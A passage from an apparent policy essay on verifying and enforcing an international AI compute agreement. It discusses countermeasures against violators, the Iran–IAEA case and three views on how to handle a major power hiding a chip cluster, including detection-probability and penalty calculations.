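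States can take countermeasures without anyone's permission. Trapp and Tang list economic sanctions, sanctions on individuals and prosecutions among the measures that states can take outside the treaty. In an AI agreement, the obvious countermeasure is to suspend the matching inspection right, as suggested earlier for conflicting domestic laws. Under international law, countermeasures should generally be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Members could also coordinate their countermeasures, as members of the chemical convention can by recommending collective measures. Countermeasures don't include force, which Trapp notes is reserved for the Security Council.

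Each step can also reduce the access inspectors still have. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, then agreed on new inspection procedures in September. On 20 November the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the September agreement void the same day. The vote was not the only cause, since Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. But before each vote, members should compare the value of the access inspectors could lose with the value of the penalty.

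### Three views on agreements with powerful states

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*, that catching a violator achieves little unless the violator expects to be worse off for it. This is the main difficulty when the violator is a major power. Suppose such a power has 5 million chips and hides 32,000 of them in a single military building, enough for the 90-day training run calculated earlier. Supporters of an agreement disagree about how to deal with that possibility.

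Some people would limit a treaty to rules that inspectors can verify, because an unverifiable rule restrains only honest states. If the estimate of the country's chips had a standard error of 2 percent, inspectors could reliably detect missing chips only if there were about 330,000 or more, so such a treaty might prohibit only hidden stocks larger than that. The state with 32,000 hidden chips would break no rule, but its rivals would at least know that the treaty did not protect them against a cluster of that size.

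But they would also give up some help from insiders. When Pasechnik exposed the Soviet germ weapons program, he was reporting a treaty breach, which gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand answers. An engineer who revealed a lawful secret cluster would only be leaking a military secret. A rule that inspectors can't check on their own may still be worth having if a witness could later prove that a state broke it.

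Others would have rival powers inspect each other, with each threatening to withdraw from the agreement if its rival cheats. A power that cheated would risk freeing its rival from the limits. This needs no court or Security Council, but withdrawal is a very large response to a small violation. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but didn't withdraw until 2019. Russia denied the breach throughout, and after the withdrawal neither country had to observe the limits.

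With one hidden cluster, the rival would have to give up inspections of 4.4 million chips over a dispute about 32,000. It probably wouldn't, and the cheating government could predict that. A matching response is more believable. The rival could announce that it was exempting 32,000 of its own chips from inspection until the other side explained itself. This would restore the balance between them, but if the danger comes from the model itself, there would be two secret projects instead of one.

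The remaining view is that imperfect checks are worth having because they make cheating harder. Splitting the cluster among several ordinary buildings, with a 30 percent loss of efficiency, would stretch the 90-day run to about 129 days. The government would also have to hide the power supply, falsify records and keep the staff quiet for years.

The risk of detection deters a government only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a secret cluster is worth 100 units to the government if nobody finds it and nothing if somebody does. With a 60 percent chance of detection, the government should expect to lose by cheating if the penalty exceeds 67 units. If the authority can block half of the detections, the chance falls to 30 percent and the penalty has to exceed 233 units, three and a half times as much. A state that can veto UN sanctions may never face a penalty of that size unless its rivals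 and suppliers impose one.

Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that he considered verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. As with the chip balance, whether verification is good enough depends on what the agreement is for. Imperfect checks seem good enough to stop a power from gaining a large lead, because inspectors would be more likely to find a program big enough to matter than a small one.

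If the agreement is meant to keep a particular dangerous model from existing, a single training run would make it fail. The run takes three months, so a few random visits a year would probably miss it. None of the three approaches would reliably stop it. Governments that sign such an agreement should prepare their defences as if somebody had already trained the model.
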